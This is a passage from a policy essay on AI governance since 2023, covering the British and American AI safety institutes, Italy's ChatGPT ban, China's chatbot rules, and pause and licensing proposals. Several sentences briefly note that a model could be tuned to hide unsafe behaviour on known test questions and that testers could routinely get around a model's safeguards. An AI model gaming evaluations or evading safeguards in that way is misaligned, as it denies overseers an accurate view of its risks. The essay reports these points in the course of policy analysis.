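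Blair and Hague pointed out that the vaccine unit used as the template had one clear task, to buy vaccines as soon as possible, whereas the AI taskforce would first have to find out where it could be useful and would need to work with far more of the civil service. They recommended an exploratory phase and noted that the taskforce's investments were still unclear. The government had chosen a budget and a type of organisation before deciding what the taskforce would do, which fits Cairney's observation that policymakers often adopt a vague solution and work out the details later.

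In November the government turned the taskforce, by then called the Frontier AI Taskforce, into a permanent AI Safety Institute. Sentinel may still have influenced this decision. Like Sentinel, the institute would test the most capable models and do its own safety research, but the government made it more modest in almost every other way.

| Feature | Sentinel as proposed | The British institute as built |
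|---|---|---|
| Remit | Test and control the strongest models, help to invent safer ones, and guide regulation | Test advanced models, do safety research and share information, without being a regulator |
| Budget | Enough to work at the cutting edge, with DeepMind's £1 billion a year as the reference | £100 million at first |
| Freedom to hire | Special legal freedoms, like those of the research agency ARIA | A unit inside a government department |
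| Technical leadership | A technical expert in overall charge, such as the head of a leading AI lab | An investor as chair, with a chief technology officer from OpenAI |
| Legal power over companies | Voluntary cooperation at first, possibly compulsory testing later | None |
| International role | The core of an international regulator within five years | One member of a network of national bodies |

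The institute did better than the red lines suggested it would. Blair and Hague thought it better not to fund such a laboratory at all than to give it too little money to matter globally, and the institute's £100 million was less than a tenth of what DeepMind spent in a year. But DeepMind's spending included building frontier models, and testing a model that somebody else has paid to train costs much less.

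Hiring also went better than they had feared. Jade Leung left OpenAI in October 2023 to become the institute's chief technology officer, taking a large pay cut, according to *Jade Leung* (Perrigo, 2024). Other well-known researchers followed from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some evidently cared more about the work than the salary, but a government cannot count on that for every post.

### Access by agreement

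No British law required a company to hand over a model. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic came to Downing Street to discuss AI. TIME reports that Sunak surprised them by turning from economic opportunities to risks, and that he persuaded each of them to let his government test new models before release. In his June speech he described this as "early or priority access".

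The government had negotiated that phrase with the companies, but not what it meant in practice. Officials first asked for the model weights, which would have let them study a model's internal workings as well as its answers. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property, and if they gave them to one government, others would ask for them too. Officials soon realised that they could run their planned tests by typing questions into a chat interface. They dropped the request and privately conceded that it had been a mistake.

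The tests ran on the companies' own computers, where staff might watch. A developer that knew the questions could adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour on those questions alone. The companies agreed to keep no logs of the government's tests and not to ask individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to type in classified information. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, explained that testers could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. A model that gives expert advice on growing the harmless virus can probably do the same for the dangerous one.

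Under this arrangement, the institute had tested 16 models by January 2025, at least three of them before their public launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

Voluntary access also limits what the institute can find out and what it can do about the results. Irving said that some experiments could be done only inside the companies, at least with the access the institute had, and that it might ask for model weights again. He also said that the science was too weak to rule out every risk. The founding document had already stated that the institute would not declare any system safe or take responsibility for release decisions. If a test goes badly, the institute can tell the developer and the government, but it cannot delay the launch.

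Outsiders can rarely judge how much difference the tests make, because the institute often keeps its results private and does not reveal whether a company acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. Irving told TIME that he also wanted to preserve good relations with the companies, and that this concern was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". Labour, which defeated Sunak in 2024, had promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models. Such rules could have replaced the agreements with legal duties, but they had not reached Parliament when TIME published its account.

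### The American institute

The United States put its institute in NIST, the agency whose facial recognition tests Whittlestone and Clark had used as an example. NIST had long measured technology but had little experience of regulating it, which suited an institute that would rely on cooperation. NIST was also short of money. TIME reported that the British institute's budget was around ten times the American one's, and that the American institute's staff worked in mouldy offices in Maryland and Colorado.

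The American institute did not sign agreements for early access with OpenAI and Anthropic until August 2024, more than a year after Sunak had obtained his promises. Two months later the White House instructed it, in a memorandum, to test new frontier models and to work with the National Security Agency on classified evaluations. The British and American teams also tested models together. In one exercise they found that a version of Claude did better than any other model they had tried on software engineering tasks that might speed up AI research, and that users could "routinely" get around its safeguards.

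President Trump's return put the institute's future in doubt, because many Republicans saw such bodies as obstacles to growth. He revoked Biden's executive order but did not close the institute. In June 2025 his administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and focused it on national security risks and the needs of American industry. CAISI kept the voluntary agreements and had extended them to five companies by mid-2026. But Trump's order of June 2026 put the National Security Agency, not CAISI, in charge of deciding which models count as covered frontier models.

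### From safety to security

Britain had already renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, when the government announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Hogarth insisted that it had concentrated on security from the start. Fortune (2025) disagreed, noting that the institute had looked at whether AI could manipulate public opinion or reinforce social biases, and had invited grant applications on those subjects. The founding document supports Fortune's account, listing biased outputs, discrimination and effects on democracy among the first things the institute would evaluate.

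The change was real but smaller than the new name suggests. Chemical, biological and cyber risks had always been central to the testing programme, and the institute still studies some effects on society, recently including a large study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people. The clearest loss was the work on bias. Fortune asked who in government would now monitor bias and had received no answer by publication.

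In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute, more than its original funding. The same package included a separate laboratory for detecting biological threats with AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. These gifts save public money, but they make the state a little more dependent on companies that the institute is supposed to examine.

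The institute also still gets access to models. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) reports that it was the only body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos models early in 2026. Cavanaugh and Singer reasonably take this as a sign of how much the developers trust the institute, but they warn that nobody knows on what terms Britain will be able to use the strongest American and Chinese systems. A promise that three executives made to one prime minister does not guarantee those terms.

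The AI Security Institute recently compared the cyber abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with those of the leading closed models. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If a test before release reveals a dangerous hacking ability, officials may therefore have only about half a year to strengthen defences before anyone can download a model with a similar ability and without the original developer's safeguards.

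### The international network

At Bletchley, governments promised to support a network of research on frontier AI safety. A year later, Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) counted ten equivalent bodies in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. In 2025, Rachovitsa counted seven institutes founded after the British one. The totals probably differ because the network also includes organisations with other names and duties, such as the EU's AI Office.

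These institutes have spread to Japan, Singapore and elsewhere, and their network is the closest anyone has come to the international role proposed for Sentinel. But Blair and Hague had in mind an organisation like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and suggested that international legislation could make membership compulsory for large AI companies. The network lets governments compare methods and run tests together, but it has no authority over companies. In 2024 the British institute asked the network to help countries agree on thresholds for severe risk and on how to respond when a model approached one, which are still the hardest parts of the problem.

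### Were the institutes the main success of 2023?

In December 2024 Leicht argued that the institutes had gained real expertise without provoking much political opposition, while most of the regulation that safety advocates had fought for was failing or under attack. Companies and interest groups organise against rules, but they resist a new research body much less. Once established, it can build credibility and use it when the next policy window opens. He thought the American institute was in danger mainly because the government had created it alongside Biden's contentious executive order. He also believed advocates should have put more of their effort into funding institutes and protecting them in law.

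Events in Britain have since provided good evidence for his view. The institute outlived the Conservative government that founded it and now has more money and is working under its third prime minister, Andy Burnham. The American case also supports his view, but less clearly. Biden's reporting rules disappeared with his order, while the institute survived under a new name by moving towards the priorities of the administration that might otherwise have closed it.

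The best test of an institute is whether it can influence a government when attention returns to AI. Britain had such a moment in November 2026, when the directors of its institute, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent the prime minister a warning, published as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). He read from it to a parliamentary committee the next day. Byrne (2026), one of the MPs asking questions, published a transcript of the session in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. In the passage Burnham quoted, the directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They considered it highly uncertain whether AI could eventually improve itself without human involvement. They also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s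 Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Whittlestone and Clark had worried in 2021 that a government might set up a "measurement body" whose findings never reached the people making decisions. This time the findings reached the prime minister within a day. Burnham then called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems, and said he would seek a deal through the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. It is still unknown whether anything binding will follow.

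Leicht's ranking looks less secure when the comparison includes the EU. In 2024 he doubted that the EU's AI Act would have much reach, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers and fine them. The British institute has deeper technical experience but no such powers. The institutes met little opposition largely because they could not force a company to do anything, and this helped them survive. In Britain that arrangement is under strain. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder. If Parliament made its access to models a legal right, the institute could insist on seeing them, but it would also start to attract the opposition it has so far avoided.

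## Italy's ChatGPT ban and China's generative AI rules

Italy's data protection authority, known as the Garante, had a legal power over AI companies that the British institute lacked. It could order a company to stop handling Italians' personal data, although it had no AI law to enforce and couldn't test unreleased models as the institute could. It gave OpenAI that order in March 2023, ten days after a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' information. Less than two weeks later, on 11 April, China's internet regulator published draft rules for chatbots, and the final version was in force by mid-August.

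### The order of 30 March

The Garante enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 privacy law. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis, such as consent, to process people's personal data, and must tell them how it uses the data. On 20 March 2023, ChatGPT leaked users' conversations and subscribers' payment information, according to *“Raccolta illecita di dati”, dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023), a report by the news agency AGI.

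The Garante's order covered much more than the leak. According to La Voce di New York's *ChatGPT bloccato in Italia* (2023), the authority objected that OpenAI had not informed the people whose data it collected. Its main complaint was that OpenAI had no legal basis for gathering personal data on a massive scale to train its models. That complaint could have applied to almost any large language model, since developers train them on huge amounts of text copied from the web.

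The order used Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, which lets a national authority temporarily limit or ban data processing. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it and gave the company 20 days to explain what it was doing to comply. ChatGPT cannot work without processing what people type, so OpenAI blocked access from Italy. The Garante's president had signed the order alone under an urgency procedure, and the full panel of commissioners ratified it on 8 April.

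### Why ChatGPT returned within a month

OpenAI offered to meet on 3 April, and its managers spoke to the commissioners by video two days later. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) listed nine measures. The authority promised to suspend the ban once OpenAI had carried out the seven due by 30 April.

OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it used personal data in training, including the data of people who had never used ChatGPT, and show it to users before they registered. It had to let people in Italy object to the use of their data and get false statements about themselves corrected, or their data erased if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI could no longer cite its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data. It had to rely on their consent or on "legitimate interest", which allows processing for a company's own purposes unless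 the individual's rights outweigh them. It also had to ask users their age and turn away anyone who said they were under 18.

The other two measures had later deadlines. OpenAI was to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and submit a plan for stronger age checks by the end of that month.

OpenAI could meet the seven urgent measures largely by rewriting web pages and adding forms, and none required it to retrain a model or discard its training data. This is probably why the dispute ended so quickly. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reports that OpenAI made its privacy policy easier to find and gave people across the EU a form for refusing the use of their data in training. ChatGPT was available in Italy again on 28 April. The Garante left the hardest question, whether OpenAI had trained its models lawfully, to an investigation that lasted another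 year and a half.

### A fine without a verdict

That investigation ended on 2 November 2024 with a €15 million fine and an order to run a six-month information campaign. According to the court that heard OpenAI's challenge (Tribunale di Roma, 2026), the Garante found that OpenAI had not reported the March 2023 leak to the authority, had not shown that it had identified a legal basis before training its models, and had explained its practices poorly. The Garante also found that OpenAI had lacked a system for checking users' ages and had not run the campaign required in 2023.

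The court annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 because the wrong country's authority had made it. Under the GDPR's one-stop shop, a company that processes data across several EU countries deals mainly with the authority in the country of its main EU establishment. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it released ChatGPT, so each national authority could act on its own territory. The company set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian order. The Irish authority formally recognised the subsidiary on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante opened proceedings that could lead to a fine.

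The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date, and it had sent Ireland only the files on continuing ones. The judge, Damiana Colla, rejected this distinction. She relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless there is already a final decision. She added that if an authority's power depended on the type of violation, a court would have to examine the merits before it knew whether the authority could act.

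She therefore never considered whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga pointed this out in June, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) gives the tally for the whole continent as "One Fine, Zero Survivors".

The case did not concern the ban of March 2023. The judge noted that the GDPR still lets any national authority concerned take provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection. The Garante could therefore probably block a chatbot again in an emergency, but if the company's main EU establishment were in Ireland, the Irish authority would normally conduct the long investigation. The Garante has continued to use its other powers on AI. Garante Privacy (2026) describes a formal warning to users of services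 such as Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff, which can generate realistic fakes from other people's voices and images.

### The Chinese rules that came before ChatGPT

China's regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, had more to build on. In *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations* (2024), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, breaks the country's AI rules into their parts and traces each to its origin. He begins with Toutiao, a news app whose algorithm chose stories to suit each reader. In a 2016 interview, its founder rejected the idea that it needed an editor-in-chief. The Communist Party had always been able to hold a person responsible for what the news featured, and its main newspaper attacked the app repeatedly over the following year.

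That conflict led to the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, in force from March 2022. In DigiChina's translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), the rules covered five types of algorithm, including ones that generate content. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people had to carry out a security assessment and, within ten working days of starting the service, file details of their algorithms in a government registry.

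The 2022 rules on "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated or AI-altered content, grew out of alarm about deepfakes after a face-swapped video of a popular actress spread in 2019. Tencent promoted "deep synthesis", a milder term than "deepfakes", in a 2020 report that also described many harmless uses. Sheehan suggests that this may have backfired, because regulators adopted the term and its much wider scope. The final text, in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), covered question-and-answer dialogue as well as fake video. Providers had to label content that might mislead the public, file with the registry and assess the security of new products that could sway opinion.

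Officials completed these rules on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release. A Chinese ChatGPT would already have needed a label, a registry entry and a security assessment, but the regulator quickly decided that these requirements were not enough. Sheehan (2023) explains in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* that officials had designed the rules for deepfakes. Labels suited fake images better than text, and the rules did not cover services that worked offline.

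### From the April draft to the Interim Measures

The new rules took their main procedures from earlier ones. The final Interim Measures (translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023) cite the 2021 rules for algorithm filing and the 2022 rules for labelling, and repeat the requirement for a security assessment.

Most of the new provisions concerned how companies build models. Providers had to use training data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and set clear rules for the people who label data by hand. The 2022 rules had few requirements for training data beyond security and personal information. Providers also became responsible for a chatbot's output as its producer, not merely as the platform carrying it.

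The regulator softened many of the draft's requirements in the final text. DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) is a translation of the draft.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Wording broad enough to reach research and development | Exempts research and use that involve no service to the public |
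| Accuracy of output | Output must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Filing and security assessment | Every public service, before launch | Only services that could influence opinion or mobilise people |
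| Forbidden output | Retraining or similar steps within three months to prevent a repeat | Correction with no fixed deadline, and a report to the authorities |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law set a penalty | None beyond those in other laws |

Sheehan had called the draft's standard for training data potentially impossible to meet, because developers collect text from millions of websites, and no developer knew how to stop a chatbot from inventing facts. The draft set off an unusually open debate among Chinese scholars, companies and officials about how to control content without holding back a young industry. The internet regulator had issued the draft alone, but six other bodies, including the economic planning agency and the science ministry, joined it in issuing the final text. They may have pushed for rules more favorable to development, though the published texts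 do not show who asked for which change.

The final text kept almost all of the draft's political controls. Providers still had to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prevent content that incited subversion or separatism. The regulator could also have foreign services blocked if they broke the rules.

### How filing became a licence

The softer wording mattered less than how officials used the registry. The 2021 rules required them to accept a complete filing within 30 working days. The Interim Measures did not change the registration process, but Sheehan found that officials began withholding acceptance of generative AI filings until they were satisfied that the model was safe enough, which made filing work much like a licence.

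A draft Chinese technical standard for safety from October 2023 allowed less than 4% of each training dataset to be objectionable and required more than 90% of a model's answers to sensitive prompts to be acceptable. By 2026, according to *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026), companies were testing each model with thousands of questions before release, on subjects ranging from subversion of state power to age discrimination, and the model had to answer at least 90% of them "correctly".

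China therefore required testing before release, while the American and British governments still relied on companies to agree to it. But the tests mainly covered what a chatbot might tell the public, not whether it could help someone build a weapon.

### Speed at the price of fit

Both regulators could act without waiting for a legislature because they used powers that earlier officials had created. Some of those powers had begun as proposals. The legal scholar Liu Deliang called for an algorithm registry in 2016, after a student died following a bogus medical treatment he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. During the drafting of the 2021 rules, an expert pointed the Chinese regulator to New York City's directory of algorithms used by its agencies. Kingdon's account of prepared ideas therefore applies to the registry, but the policy window for it opened before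 ChatGPT existed.

The disadvantage of relying on an old law is that it directs a regulator towards the harms its drafters had in mind. The Garante could ask whether OpenAI was entitled to use people's data, but the GDPR gave it no obvious way to ask whether GPT-4 could help with a cyberattack. In China, as Zou and Zhang observe, the Interim Measures focused particularly on the safety and security of information content. The Measures exempt models that do not serve the public, so they would not apply to a dangerous model still inside a company's laboratory.

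That was a smaller drawback in 2023 than it would be now. Chatbots had already leaked conversations and fabricated claims about real people, while most of the catastrophic harms were still predictions. Regulators can also apply an old law beyond its main purpose. The Garante used data protection law to demand age checks, which served child safety as much as privacy.

China's approach has lasted better, partly because its regulator could revise its own rules. Italy's regulator had to work within an EU regulation it could not amend, and a court could overrule it. Chinese officials issued stricter labelling measures in March 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites both the 2021 and 2022 rules as part of its legal basis. Chinese regulators also learned from repeated contact with companies. In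 early meetings about the registry, company representatives had to use metaphors to explain their algorithms, but by 2026 Sheehan judged enforcement to be far more streamlined and reasonable.

The rules slowed companies down at first. Some waited several months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. China's best models still largely caught up with American ones, though American companies have since regained some of their lead. Sheehan does not credit regulation for China's progress and puts more weight on researchers, capital and computing power. China's experience is good evidence that a country can impose heavy rules and still compete, but it does not show how much sooner Chinese companies might have caught up without them.

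## Proposals for a pause and for licensing

Chinese officials turned their existing registry into something close to a licence for chatbots. In the United States, company heads and senators called for licensing powerful models in 2023, and tens of thousands of people asked developers to pause training larger ones. Both proposals had famous supporters and wide press coverage, but neither became law.

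### What the pause letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause should be public and verifiable, and include every key developer. If companies could not arrange this quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Developers and independent experts should use the time to write shared safety protocols that would make the developers' systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

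More than 27,000 people had signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter by early May, including Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI developer Stability AI. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute said it did not want to halt all AI research or withdraw products already on the market.

The request would have been hard to turn into a legal rule. The letter gave no way to tell whether an unfinished model would be more powerful than GPT-4, and the FAQs replaced "more powerful" with "larger", which is a different test. OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it had used to train GPT-4, so even the institute relied on an outside estimate when it charted the figures in April. The letter also did not specify who would verify the pause or what would happen to a company that kept training.

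### Was there a text to adopt?

On 12 April the institute published *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a 14-page paper with seven recommendations for governments, none of which was a moratorium. The institute now described the pause as lasting until developers had adequate safety protocols, which could take far longer than six months.

The recommendation on computing power came closest to controlling training. Governments would let a developer use large amounts of specialised computing only after it had completed a full risk assessment, with a plan for reducing harm. They would monitor data centres, and software built into the chips would alert regulators to unauthorised training runs. The institute was in effect proposing a training permit, a month before Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing requirement. It also wanted outside auditors to certify powerful models before release, and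 developers of general-purpose systems to be strictly liable for harm, even if they had not been careless.

Parts of the paper drew on ideas prepared before ChatGPT. The institute took its plan for national AI agencies from a December 2021 blueprint by the economist Anton Korinek. Under that blueprint, an agency would decide which systems needed oversight, require impact assessments and act on the risks the assessments revealed. On monitoring compute, the institute cited evidence submitted to a British review in August 2022 by Jess Whittlestone and others, including Anthropic staff. On enforcement, it cited Shavit's proposal for chip logs.

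An official could therefore have used this material to start drafting a law on agencies or compute, but not one on the moratorium itself, because nobody had written a penalty, a procedure for lifting it or a definition of the models it covered. The plan was also partly circular, because a compulsory pause would have needed the monitoring system that the pause was supposed to give governments time to build.

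On 30 May the institute acknowledged in *FLI on a Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps* (2023) that there had been "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown". When the six months ran out in September, it credited the letter in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) with starting a global conversation about AI risk. The institute is a poor judge of its own influence, but the letter had asked companies to act first and did not need a legal text to draw attention.

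### Four outlines of a licence

Altman made the best-known call for licensing at a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023 (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). He proposed a new agency that would license work on models above a set level of capability and could withdraw the licence of a developer that broke the safety rules. Models would have to pass tests for dangerous capabilities, such as copying themselves, and independent auditors would check the results.

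Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman which systems the law should cover. Altman thought a compute threshold would be easiest but preferred one based on capabilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He wanted to exempt smaller companies, researchers and open-source models.

Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and built the supercomputer used to develop GPT-4. A week after the hearing, its paper *Governing AI* endorsed Altman's licensing idea and added a second licence, for data centres. Developers would need permission to train and to deploy highly capable models, and could do so only in data centres whose operators met cybersecurity and physical security standards. They would also have to give advance notice of large training runs and let outside experts test their models before release. Microsoft suggested starting with a compute threshold and soon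 replacing it with one based on capabilities.

In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* presented licensing as one option among several. Another was for a government authority to set binding safety standards and punish companies that broke them. Anderljung and colleagues doubted that voluntary certification would be enough, but warned that regulators could stifle innovation. The paper's 24 authors included Korinek, Whittlestone, Shavit and Gillian Hadfield, the people behind the agency blueprint, the compute-monitoring proposal, the chip logs and the model registry. Several others worked at OpenAI. According to a note in the paper, the listed authors did not necessarily endorse every claim.

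Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published the fourth outline in September. Their framework covered the most ground, because it applied to risky uses such as facial recognition as well as to models like GPT-4. Companies would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, control their data and report harmful incidents. Microsoft supported the framework within days in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023).

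| Proposal | Who would need a licence | For what activity | From which body | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's testimony, May 2023 | Developers of models above a capability or compute threshold | Development and release | A new federal agency | Loss of the licence |
| Microsoft's blueprint, May 2023 | Developers of highly capable models, and operators of the data centres they use | Training, deployment and running the data centre | A new regulator | Not specified |
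| *Frontier AI Regulation*, July 2023 | Developers of frontier models | Deployment, and possibly development | An unnamed government authority | Sanctions, with no amounts |
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework, September 2023 | Developers of sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses | Developing such models, with testing before deployment | An independent oversight body | Action by the oversight body and lawsuits by people harmed, with no amounts |

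The idea of an agency was thus prepared in advance, but its supporters worked out the licence during 2023, and only in outline. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). A year later, AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) listed the framework as proposed and not enacted.

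### Why neither became law

Lack of detail was an obvious obstacle. At Altman's hearing, Senator Mazie Hirono said she could not envision a licensing scheme broad enough for a technology this vast. CSET, the Georgetown think tank, pointed out that a regulator would first need definitions of safety, responsibility and harm. But adding detail was not enough. In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations take part in a federal evaluation. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports a fine of $1 million for each day a company deployed a model without clearance. Congress did not pass the bill, even though it included the threshold and penalty that the framework had lacked.

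The need for legislation probably mattered more. President Biden's officials could demand test results without Congress, but they needed a new law to forbid a training run. Senator Dick Durbin said at the hearing that the founders had created the Senate to "slow things down". Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, and three colleagues later produced a framework that left most of the drafting to committees, according to National Journal's *Senators release bipartisan AI regulatory framework, but legislation remains far away*. Four other senators proposed federal oversight of the largest models in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, but they were still seeking public comment and had not decided whether a new agency should run the oversight.

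Many people also feared that a licence would protect the companies asking for it. Victor Menaldo, the political economist who criticised the White House commitments, had warned that established firms could shape rules to suit themselves. To guard against this, Blumenthal and Hawley asked for strict conflict-of-interest rules at the new body. Altman proposed requiring licences only above a high threshold. Start-ups would then not need one until they were big enough to compete with OpenAI, but that is when a slow or biased regulator could hurt them most.

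Developers of open models also objected to licensing. Jeremy Howard, a researcher who builds free AI software, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (July 2023) that it would concentrate power in the few organisations with full access to the strongest models. Licensing is also hard to apply to open models, because a regulator that withdraws a licence cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The regulator would therefore have to be much stricter before release, or ban the release of weights altogether. Meta, which published the weights of Llama 2 that month, had reason to resist this. These objections made licensing harder to agree on, but in 2023 the senators had not yet written a bill that could be defeated.

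People disagreed about these proposals because they disagreed about how dangerous AI was. Senator Lindsey Graham compared powerful models to nuclear power plants, which nobody may build without a licence. Christina Montgomery of IBM called AI "just a tool" at the same hearing. She opposed a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Senator John Kennedy worried that Congress might damage a technology that many of its members did not understand.

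Even supporters of strong controls disagreed about when to impose them. The pause letter's signatories wanted developers to stop at GPT-4. Altman told Hirono that the licence was meant for when models approached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, and not for what they could do in 2023. His argument was a reasonable case for preparing early, but it also gave busy legislators a reason to wait.

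The best explanation for why licensing was not adopted is that officials lacked the legal power to impose it, since they did adopt related ideas, such as compute thresholds and reporting duties, that they could carry out without Congress. The pause had a more basic problem, which was that developers were competing with one another and nobody had a ready way to make them all stop together.

### Mandatory controls return in 2026

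Three years later OpenAI was again asking Congress for binding rules. On 9 September its head of global affairs argued in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that voluntary commitments were not enough given AI's growing role in AI research.

Lehane kept two of Altman's three requests from 2023, common safety tests and independent assessment, but did not mention a licence. He also kept Altman's preference for judging models by capability. He wanted the rules to apply only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories, and warned against entrenching incumbents or turning safety rules into restrictions on open models. OpenAI had in effect accepted its critics' main objections to licensing. It had also come to support several California bills that it had previously declined to endorse, a change Lehane attributed to a recent jump in capabilities.

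He went further than Altman on one point, calling for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. The Future of Life Institute had made that demand in 2023, though OpenAI had also said, in a statement quoted in the pause letter, that developers might one day need to limit the growth of compute.

The bills in Congress mostly reuse the less intrusive designs of 2023. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) describes the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, introduced in March, which would make the largest developers disclose how they train their models. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework included similar disclosures alongside its licence. In July, Representative Trahan's office published the text of the FRONTIER Act as *The Frontier Act* (2026). It defines a foundation model in almost the same words as California's SB 53 and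 uses the same term, "frontier AI framework", for a developer's written safety plan. The shared wording is good evidence that the drafters started from the state law, and so indirectly from the companies' scaling policies. The 2025 Hawley-Blumenthal bill remains closer to a licence than either of these bills.

Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under a licence, a developer must satisfy the regulator before it can proceed. Anthropic's draft would instead put the burden of proof on the government, which might have little time and know less about the model than the company did. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than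 the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, in wording that the company conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026, and any bill still unfinished when the new Congress meets in January will lapse.

Others have gone to court to get something like the pause. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, November 2026). They rely on California's existing law against unfair business practices, so they do not need Congress to act. They cite the companies' own warnings, as the pause letter did. Unlike the letter, a court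 order would bind the companies, but the judge would first have to decide which models it covered.

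## Proposals for new international institutions

In May 2023, Sam Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency, and six days later he and two OpenAI colleagues proposed an international agency. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviewed 49 proposals for new international AI bodies, some made years before ChatGPT. Governments founded no new international organisation during the 2023 window, which suggests that early preparation was not enough. They have since set up two of the mildest proposals at the United Nations, a scientific panel and a regular forum for talks.

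### Seven jobs for an international body

Maas and Villalobos sort the proposals into seven models, according to what the new body would do.

| Function | Existing example | What an AI version would do |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Summarise the evidence on AI without recommending policies |
| Political agreement | G20, climate conferences | Give governments a place to negotiate shared norms |
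| Coordination of regulation | International Civil Aviation Organization | Set common standards and help countries apply them |
| Enforcement | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Inspect developers or data centres and police restrictions |
| Emergency response | Financial Stability Board | Warn of dangerous incidents and coordinate the reaction |
| Joint research | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Pool scientists, money and computers |
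| Benefit sharing | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries | Give countries access to AI they could not build or afford |

Maas and Villalobos do not assume that a new body is the best answer. They note that states increasingly prefer to extend existing organisations and rules, and that the United States has been moving from treaties towards non-binding agreements.

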